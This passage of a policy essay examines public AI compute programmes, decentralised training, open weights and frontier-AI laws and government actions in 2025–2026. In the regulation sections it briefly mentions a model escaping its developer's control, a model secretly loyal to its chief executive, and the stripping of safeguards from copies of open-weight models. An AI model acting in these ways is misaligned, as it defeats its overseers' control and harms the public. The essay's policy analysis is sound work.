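In November the agency recommended that independent researchers be able to use CalCompute to test advanced AI systems for dangerous flaws. It proposed funding this with a surcharge on the fees developers pay outside organisations to verify their systems. The surcharge would protect the cluster from another bad budget year, but it would also make outside verification more expensive, which seems at odds with the programme's safety purpose.

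### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,444 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The first stage cost £250 million, and *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts total investment in the two clusters at about £350 million by 2030. Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small companies can use them for free, according to Baroness Lloyd's parliamentary answer on *Artificial Intelligence*. They apply through calls for proposals in which the government sets the priorities.

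Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports an official evaluation which found that researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. The count of projects is firmer evidence than the users' opinions, because people who receive free supercomputer time have good reason to praise it. The evaluators found that capacity had met demand at first but was becoming tight, partly because a government venture fund now gives computing time to start-ups.

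Another government-commissioned study estimates that Britain needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours of AI computing a year, and that national programmes meet about 15 percent of demand. These figures are inconsistent, because 15 percent of 33 billion is about a hundred times the 48 million hours that Isambard-AI could supply at most each year. The percentage may reflect how many users rely on national facilities rather than how much computing they receive.

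The UK government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public compute by 2030 and to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold, according to a ministerial answer on *Artificial Intelligence*. That multi-year budget is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The EU has more powerful machines. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second European system of the same class should arrive in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)). EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, allocates the EU's share of time on these machines, and the host countries allocate the rest.

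In July 2026 the EU also invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", data centres for training advanced AI. It hopes for more than €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). If private investors provide two-thirds of the money, they will probably expect a say in who uses the chips.

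### Apertus and other publicly funded models

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The larger model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in more than a thousand languages. Its training ran on Alps, a public supercomputer with about 10,800 Nvidia chips.

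The universities' joint AI programme decides which projects can use its share of the Alps supercomputer, which is more than 20 million chip-hours a year. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would be worth over $40 million. Anyone can use the finished model without permission, even commercially. The developers published the weights, their code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They can count downloads but can't know how many people run copies.

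Other public models have had narrower aims. France's public research centre supported BLOOM, an open model that an international collaboration trained on a French state supercomputer. Sweden built GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Nordic languages. These are good uses of public money, since a company may see little profit in serving a small language well.

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) ranks projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness". At the lowest level, a company shares useful software but keeps control of it. OLMo, a fully open American model, reaches only the fifth level because it relies on commercial computing. Spain's Alia is at the top because its data, model and computing are all public. Sieker and colleagues want governments to ensure that at least one fully open model stays close to the frontier. Apertus was not close to the frontier even when it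 came out, since it was trained with about a third as much computation as GPT-4, which was then more than two years old.

### How the public machines compare with a private one

Cottier and Bye's estimates imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. The three public machines below use H100s or closely related chips, so their chip counts can be roughly compared with that figure.

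| Site | Who pays for it | Chips, in H100s | How many it would take to equal Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | UK government | 5,444 | About 200 |
| Alps | Swiss government | About 10,800 | About 100 |
| JUPITER | EU and Germany | About 24,000 | About 45 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | About 1.1 million | 1 |

Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have only a tenth of the power of Colossus 2, which will not be the largest site for long. The seven European gigafactories would together cost €30 billion, about as much as a single one-gigawatt private data centre.

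A few hundred chips are enough to run an open-weight model for a ministry or test it for hidden flaws, but not to train a rival to Claude Fable 5.2. Governments that describe public compute programmes as a way to catch up with the leading companies are therefore promising more than the programmes' budgets allow.

### Training one model over the internet

Decentralised training might avoid the need for one enormous site. Different owners contribute machines in different places, and the machines train a single model together.

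During training in a data centre, each group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups combine their results over very fast cables so that every copy of the model changes in the same way, then repeat the process many thousands of times. Home and office internet connections are hundreds of times slower, so machines training this way across continents would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's results.

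Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and each takes two bytes to store. One full update is then 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at a gigabit per second. If the computing for each step takes 10 seconds, the waiting time depends on how often the sites combine their results:

| When the sites combine results | Computing | Sending | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 94% |
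| After every 100 steps | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 14% |
| After every 100 steps, with updates compressed to half the size | 1,000 seconds | 80 seconds | 7% |
| After every 500 steps | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 3% |

Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that several sites can train a model together while combining their results only occasionally. In their method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then sends only the total change. The sites average these changes, update their copies and repeat the process. The copies diverge between updates because they are trained on different text, so too long an interval wastes some of the training. With eight sites and small models, combining changes every 500 steps worked about as well as combining them after every step.

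The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents. The run used at most 112 H100s at once, in servers of eight. Each server had to hold the whole model, and such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the contributors were mostly companies and institutions. The Covenant-72B paper, published in March 2026, reported a much larger run, the largest of its kind at that point, which anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval.

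A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. It gives the figures for the first three models below. The other two are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Where it trained | Calculations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | An eighth |
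| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Apertus 70B | One public supercomputer | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Private data centre | About 2 × 10²⁵ | About 40 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Private data centre | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 times |

Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, less than a year and a half later, so decentralised runs are growing quickly. But frontier runs are growing too, and they are still a thousand times larger. Better methods can reduce the time chips spend waiting, but somebody still has to own and power the chips.

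Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. Each machine can attempt problems on its own and send back only the text of its attempts, which is much smaller than a set of weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. However, it started from an open-weight model by Alibaba, so a large company had already done the expensive initial training. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 chips in a single cluster.

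### Spreading the hardware and spreading the decisions

Prime Intellect decided how to design INTELLECT-1, what data to train it on and when to stop training. The owners of the machines could join or leave, but they didn't make these decisions. One organisation can therefore control a project that runs on three continents.

Apertus was trained in one building, but public universities made the decisions and published enough for outsiders to check them. This matters more for pluralism than where the chips are. A decentralised project could also share decisions, for example by letting contributors vote on the training data or on whether to release the weights, but decentralised training doesn't require it.

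Scattered hardware makes a project harder to shut down, because no single landlord or government controls all of it. That protects legitimate projects from arbitrary orders, but it would protect reckless ones just as well, and regulators who search for dangerous training runs by looking for huge data centres would miss them. This is a small worry at the present scale, since governments would do better to watch the runs that are a thousand times larger.

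### Why open weights and public compute need each other

Open weights are a tool of governance because they limit what a developer can do after releasing a model. It can't raise the price, withdraw the model from a country or secretly change how it behaves for people who hold their own copies. Outsiders can also examine the model without asking permission. But someone still has to run it, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 H100s just to hold them. Tan and colleagues compare such models to a library in which every book is free but nobody can find one without hiring a private guide.

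Users without their own chips still depend on the cloud companies, as Narechania and Sitaraman warned. Public funding for running models might help, but Tan and colleagues point out that companies that release open models, such as Meta, also gain when others pay to run them.

Public compute doesn't end dependence on AI developers if the best models are closed. A public agency could buy access to Claude or ChatGPT and share it among universities, but the developer could still withdraw the model, and the agency would decide which universities got it. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, concludes that each remedy replaces one gatekeeper with another. Open weights alone leave power with whoever owns the chips, while whoever writes the allocation rules gains it under public compute alone.

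Lovén goes further and argues that half of such a package can be worse than none, because powerful companies adapt to the half that exists and exploit what is missing. That is possible, but Lovén gives no example of this happening, and it seems too strong as a general claim. Hundreds of research teams have used AIRR and NAIRR without any guarantee of open weights, and it's hard to see how they would be better off without the chips.

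The practical conclusion, that governments should tie the two together, is more convincing. A public cluster could reserve time for developers who promise to publish their weights, as Sieker and colleagues recommend for fully open projects. Britain took a step in this direction in June 2026 by funding access to computing for open-source developers (Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026)). The licence matters too. Meta's licence for its Llama models let the company revoke permission to use them, and Meta could stop releasing new ones. In May 2025 people downloaded one Llama model about six million times a month and a comparable OLMo model 29,000 times, so most users of open models were relying on a company's continued goodwill.

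### Letting the users govern

A commons would give users a say in the rules, which neither open weights nor public compute does. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes a commons from a resource that is open to everybody. A pasture that anyone may use without limit can be ruined by overgrazing, whereas in a commons a defined group shares the pasture under rules that its members can change. Ostrom drew eight principles from lasting commons like this, and Garrido-Merchán applies them to AI.

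For a shared cluster, the principles would roughly mean that members know who belongs and what they are sharing. The rules for rationing computing time would suit local needs and reflect what members contribute, and most of those affected could help change them. Monitors would answer to the members, penalties would start small, and members would have a quick, cheap forum for settling disputes. The state would recognise the group's right to run itself, and local clusters would join larger federations to handle problems they can't solve alone.

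Existing programmes meet some of these conditions but are weak on shared rule-making. NAIRR's new operations centre will set up a user forum and collect feedback, which gives users much less say than a vote would. Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute consortium, told StateScoop that "we need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology", but California has not yet decided who would govern the cluster.

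Such rules suit chips because one team's use leaves less for others. Copying model weights takes nothing from anyone, but it allows free-riding, since a company can build on a community's work, improve its closed products and return nothing. Garrido-Merchán also warns of "openwashing", in which a developer calls a model open while withholding important parts. An irrigation canal can last for generations with modest repairs that its users make themselves, but a computing cluster needs expensive new chips every few years, so an AI commons will probably always depend on a government or a large donor.

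Konwinski's proposed research commons would retain this dependence. Funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, it would bring together leading researchers from many institutions and give them frontier-scale computing, state-of-the-art models and support staff. Konwinski concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but expects limited resources to lead its researchers to new designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook.

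This is modelled on the early internet, whose inventors kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them without permission. The internet is an encouraging example of what open foundations can lead to, but a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while each new frontier model costs billions. Konwinski also doesn't explain who would divide the computing time. If a thousand teams wanted frontier-scale runs and the commons had capacity for three, a committee would have to refuse nearly everyone, and although it might be fairer than a company, researchers would still need its permission.

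### Slow purchases and changing governments

Critics expect public AI to be slow, and the evidence is mixed. AIRR's evaluators called the speed of setting up its two machines "remarkable" for a government project. The next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, has gone less smoothly. The Labour government and its predecessor argued at length about whether anyone had set aside money for it. In autumn 2026 the centre that will host it was still choosing a supplier and expected service to begin in early 2028 (EPCC (2026)). If spending on frontier compute keeps tripling each year, the frontier will be about five times larger by then. AIRR's machines have already lost ground on a smaller scale. In a year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings and Dawn from 92nd to 117th, although nothing went wrong at either site.

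A companion study for the British government estimates that public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for every pound spent. Even if correct, this figure measures only economic benefit. A cluster could pay for itself through better drug research without changing who controls frontier AI.

Whoever funds public compute can withdraw the money, as California did, or favour some users over others. A minister could direct computing time towards friendly companies or away from researchers who criticise government policy. Tan and colleagues answer the charge that public projects are inefficient and prone to capture by citing GPS, the internet and CERN. These examples show that public institutions can do excellent technical work, but they are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how well such projects usually turn out. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*,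 propose more specific protections, including long-term funding and rules that keep industry lobbyists away from decisions. Several facilities with separate funders would also help, because a researcher rejected by one could apply to another.

### The same chip suppliers

Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER all use Nvidia chips, and Dawn uses chips from Intel, which is also American. A public cluster reduces its owner's dependence on cloud companies, but the owner still depends on a chip designer and on US export policy. The cluster keeps some value as a fallback because chips that have already arrived keep working after an export ban. The owner could keep existing services running for some years but could not expand them.

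Davies and Vipra divide public compute into general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller sites, and vouchers that users spend with commercial providers. Vouchers are the quickest to introduce, but they risk subsidising the dominant companies. A government that owns its compute avoids paying the cloud companies' margin, but it still pays Nvidia's. Chip suppliers can also become major funders of public research. Nvidia provided slightly more than half of the support for a $152 million project, backed by NSF in 2025, to build open models for science.

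### What nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights reduces the developer's power over users, but it also makes it harder for anyone to stop the worst of those users. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the company can't fix or withdraw the copies that other people hold, and anyone with modest resources can retrain a copy to ignore its safeguards.

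EleutherAI's experiments suggest a partial remedy. EleutherAI and its collaborators removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, so the models never learned the material. Teaching it to these models afterwards was much harder than teaching it to models with ordinary safeguards. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the question, and the method is less promising for hacking, because attacking software requires largely the same knowledge as writing it.

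This is not a pressing problem for the public models of 2026, since Apertus adds little risk beyond that of stronger Chinese models that are equally free. It would become pressing if governments brought a public model to the frontier. The laboratory could then keep the weights private and let researchers study the model's internal workings over a monitored connection, as the US National Deep Inference Fabric does for models that are already open. That would preserve most of the scientific value, but the laboratory would again decide who gets access, and a later government could close the connection.

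## What regulation and government intervention have done so far

Laws and government orders can stop the leading developers from releasing a dangerous model or hiding a failure, whereas public compute only gives people an alternative to those developers. By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws covering the most capable models. The US federal government had no such law, but it had made two leading companies hold back models.

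### How rules restrain a company without breaking it up

A disclosure rule makes a developer explain what it has built and how it handles the risks. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so cautious ones might promise very little. But according to the Legislature's analysis, the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes the promises harder to abandon when a rival catches up.

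Developers must also publish a report on each frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must include the model's intended uses. The largest companies must also include the results of risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. The EU requires developers to make similar disclosures to regulators instead of the public. Regulators can receive secrets that would be dangerous to publish, but public reports also inform journalists, customers and other governments.

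Incident-reporting rules require companies to tell officials about failures they might prefer to keep quiet. California narrowed its reporting requirement before passing it into law. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, companies must now report some kinds of incident only if they cause harm. Companies can keep near misses of those kinds secret, although a near miss might reveal the same fault as a disaster.

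Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers to stop certain employees from disclosing a danger to the public or a breach of the law. This protection applies only to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something strange might not qualify. It will also be less useful if AI systems replace most of the staff.

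Lawmakers can go further than requiring developers to publish information. They can also require an outside audit, or let officials delay or withdraw a model. SB 53 does neither, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model.

These laws were written mainly for accidents and misuse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive would not have escaped control. According to the Assembly's analysis, the law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, so it offers little protection against an official who uses AI to gather power legally.

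### Four laws compared

SB 53 and the EU's rules both set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, while the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a "systemic risk." By the estimates given earlier, Grok 4 exceeds both thresholds, the original GPT-4 exceeds only the European one, and the Swiss model Apertus falls below both.

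The American laws then add a size test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a "large" frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. New York had planned to define large developers by their compute use, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state switched to a revenue test to match California.

| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Main duties | In force |
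|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours; register with the state and disclose certain owners | January 2027 |
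| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other states, plus independent audits every year from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents to the Commission | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Illinois was the first state to require annual audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law is more adaptable than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, whereas a California agency only reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes. New York also makes large developers pay for the administration of their disclosures (Cybersecurity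 Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). This protects the office from budget cuts, though a regulator that depends on funding from a few companies may be reluctant to drive one of them away.

The maximum fines differ enormously. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU it is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in August 2026, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while the European maximum is almost $2 billion.

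Such small fines can still matter to a company that fears bad publicity or a lawsuit more than the penalty, but they would hardly deter one that expected to gain a decisive lead by hiding what it was doing. California's law is less than a year old and two of the others have not yet taken effect, so there is little evidence about how developers behave under any of them.

### What cloud companies could record and enforce

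A regulator that relies on developers' own reports may never hear about a secret training run. Cloud companies could be a second source of information, because most developers rent chips from them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of their largest customers, check what those customers say they are doing, help secure the models, and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules.

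A training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would be hard to overlook. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that speed, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. The cloud company already counts those hours to bill the customer. It could also record who paid, who owned the customer and how many chips worked together, and pass this to a regulator when the total crossed the threshold.

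If the customer divided the work equally among three cloud companies, each would see only a third of the calculations, which is below the threshold, so the regulator would need to combine their records. Hours alone also don't show what the chips were doing. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using enough chips to do the same amount of work in under two days, but many of them were serving customers. Cloud companies can get some evidence of what the chips are doing from how heavily they communicate with each other, without reading the customer's data.

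This system would be weakest for developers that own their data centres. Google, for example, would be keeping records on itself, so the regulator would need its own inspectors. A duty to enforce the rules would also give cloud companies an excuse to disconnect rival developers that rent their chips. A safer system would let cloud companies keep the records but require an order from a regulator or a court before they cut anyone off.

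President Biden's 2023 executive order planned reporting duties for AI developers and for cloud companies with foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Interest in such controls continues in relation to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to block Chinese companies from using American data centres remotely, which would require cloud companies to know who their customers are.

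### A voluntary order and a licence in practice

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was strong enough to qualify for review, and could give the government early access for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no mandatory licence. Just Security points out that a mandatory licence would have required Congress to pass a law or the order to invoke an existing one.

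Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

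*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licence, although no single one does. OpenAI had agreed to the limits, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner developed his analysis in October for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says the government had finished its framework for early access but hadn't published it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a developer that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

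People who disagree with Conner about most things reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already argued that the voluntary order was really a system of compulsory approval. OpenAI said that such government access should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some people in the industry missed Biden-style regulation. That is understandable, because a published rule, even one they dislike, lets companies plan, which they can't do when officials decide privately on each new model.

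The June order could still lead to something better. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supports the plan for a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, because any workable licence would need one. This is a fair point about technical capacity, but a good test would not make public who gets early access or give developers a way to appeal.

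### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic had begun earlier, over military contracts. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep the company's products out of defence work. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems within a day of the government's move against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

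The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. But the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

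Because the two designations rest on different laws, Anthropic can win one case and still be excluded under the other designation. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the result, since it could also apply to OpenAI or Google. Any developer that keeps its weights and updates its own models can influence them. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could alter or disable its systems during a war. But a government that can punish a supplier for asking for limits in its contract can bypass one of Forethought's safeguards against a coup.

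Competition made this easier because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. At least one real case now supports Davidson's concern about companies too weak to refuse a government.

### Whether the government checked private power or took it over

The June order did restrain a private company. Anthropic had decided to release a model with unusual hacking abilities, and an outside body with legal authority overruled it. That body later obtained conditions on security and reporting. People who think a few companies should not make such decisions alone have some reason to welcome this. Conner, a harsh critic, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

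But the power to decide went from a company to a few officials, and very little of it went to anyone else. Congress had not set a standard for withdrawing a model. No court had to approve the order first, the public could not read it, and the later framework remained secret too. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party's national committee early access to the best models before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under a secret system, nobody outside the government and the company would find out.

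The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, worries that if developers need government approval to earn revenue from a model, officials could demand changes to the model's output on politics, and developers may quietly agree. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order against Anthropic was partly a continuation of the Pentagon feud. This is unconfirmed, since the government also had a plausible security reason. A published standard would have made it easier to tell whether the order was motivated by security or the feud.

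California's SB 53 applies to every developer above its thresholds and sets out their duties in advance, but it can't stop a release. The June order stopped a release within hours but set no general rule. Conner wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict a model quickly, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision.

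### Amodei's plan to slow development

Some of the pressure for rules comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slower pace. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected and Washington called it a hoax, according to Parekh.

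Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into an outline for legislation at the end of November. He still opposes a general pause, because he thinks AI has great benefits and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
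- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test each model, and the government could block its release, internal use or training.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

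If the duties began at training and internal use, they would cover models that a company never releases. The evaluators would work inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks, so the government could notice such models.

Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It has begun moving over 100 technical staff to safety and related work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so the company can reverse them.

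The difference between 14 and 90 days shows why Amodei wants a law. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about 93 days behind the leader, so a company with a lead of that size could lose nearly all of it by waiting 90 days alone. If its rivals had to wait too, their order might hardly change. In Gan's more general model of the race, labs likewise accepted delays under a common rule that none would choose alone. The law would not bind Chinese developers, however, and Amodei estimates that the American lead over them is rarely more than six to twelve months. He therefore combines the plan with tighter controls on chips, data-centre access and the copying of models.

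A waiting period would also be hard to enforce. Research that makes a model more reliable may make it both safer and more useful, and a company would be tempted to call all such work safety research. The embedded evaluators would have to decide what counts, and they might come to share the company's views.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the President would probably veto anything they passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

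### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

Six weeks before the November plan, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill was much gentler on developers than the plan. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

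The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself but would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

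| | October draft bill | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Organisations that register with the government but need no licence | Government agencies or licensed organisations |
| What the government could stop | A model's release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Who would decide | A federal court | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law would override some of them | Federal law would set a minimum |

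Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but only the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects that evaluators without licences would compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. But he objects that the Commerce Department could never set or update safety standards under the draft, so only Congress could strengthen the rules after the states had lost the power to do so.

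Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also argued that a power to block models needs protection against abuse, and that a court can act quickly in an emergency, as it can for urgent workplace dangers.

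Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that workplace dangers are limited, whereas AI could cause irreversible harm. He would let officials withdraw a model first and argue in court afterwards. He thinks officials already do this, as the Fable 5 case showed, but in a terrible, improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

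People disagree about whether it is worse to suspend a model too late or without good reason. Even a week of hearings may be too long if the model can help build a bioweapon. But an administration with a grudge against a company could suspend its main product, and a week without it could force the company to give in before any judge hears the case. A time limit might meet both concerns. Officials could suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would lapse after, say, ten days unless a court extended it on published grounds.

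It is also unclear how much the draft would have protected Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that it barred every other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the government could have repeated the June order even if the draft had become law.

### Whether rules protect the companies they restrain

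Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests partly on the cost of compliance. Large companies may welcome expensive rules if the expense hurts smaller rivals more. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 10 percent for one that takes in $200 million. The smaller company might then earn no profit, so a rule that applies equally to both could leave the larger one with less competition.

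A threshold of $500 million changes the result:

| Annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | None |
| $400 million | 5% | None |
| Just over $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Small companies now have an advantage over large ones, and the burden is heaviest for companies that have just crossed the revenue threshold. A developer that grew from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would spend the entire increase on compliance. It might limit its growth or sell itself to a larger rival instead. Legislators can reduce this effect by adding duties gradually as companies grow. California does this to some extent by requiring smaller frontier developers to publish a simpler report on each model.

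Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says that SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, potentially including major investors, when determining whether the developer is large. If a $10 billion company controlled the $200 million start-up in the example, the start-up would count as large and might again spend 10 percent of its own revenue on compliance, though the cost would be only about 0.2 percent of the two companies' combined revenue. This rule stops a technology giant from avoiding the law by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary, but it also gives independent start-ups another reason to be careful about which investors they accept.

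The cost argument against the state laws is therefore weak, especially since few small companies can afford to train a model above the compute threshold. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, about 200 times the invented compliance cost.

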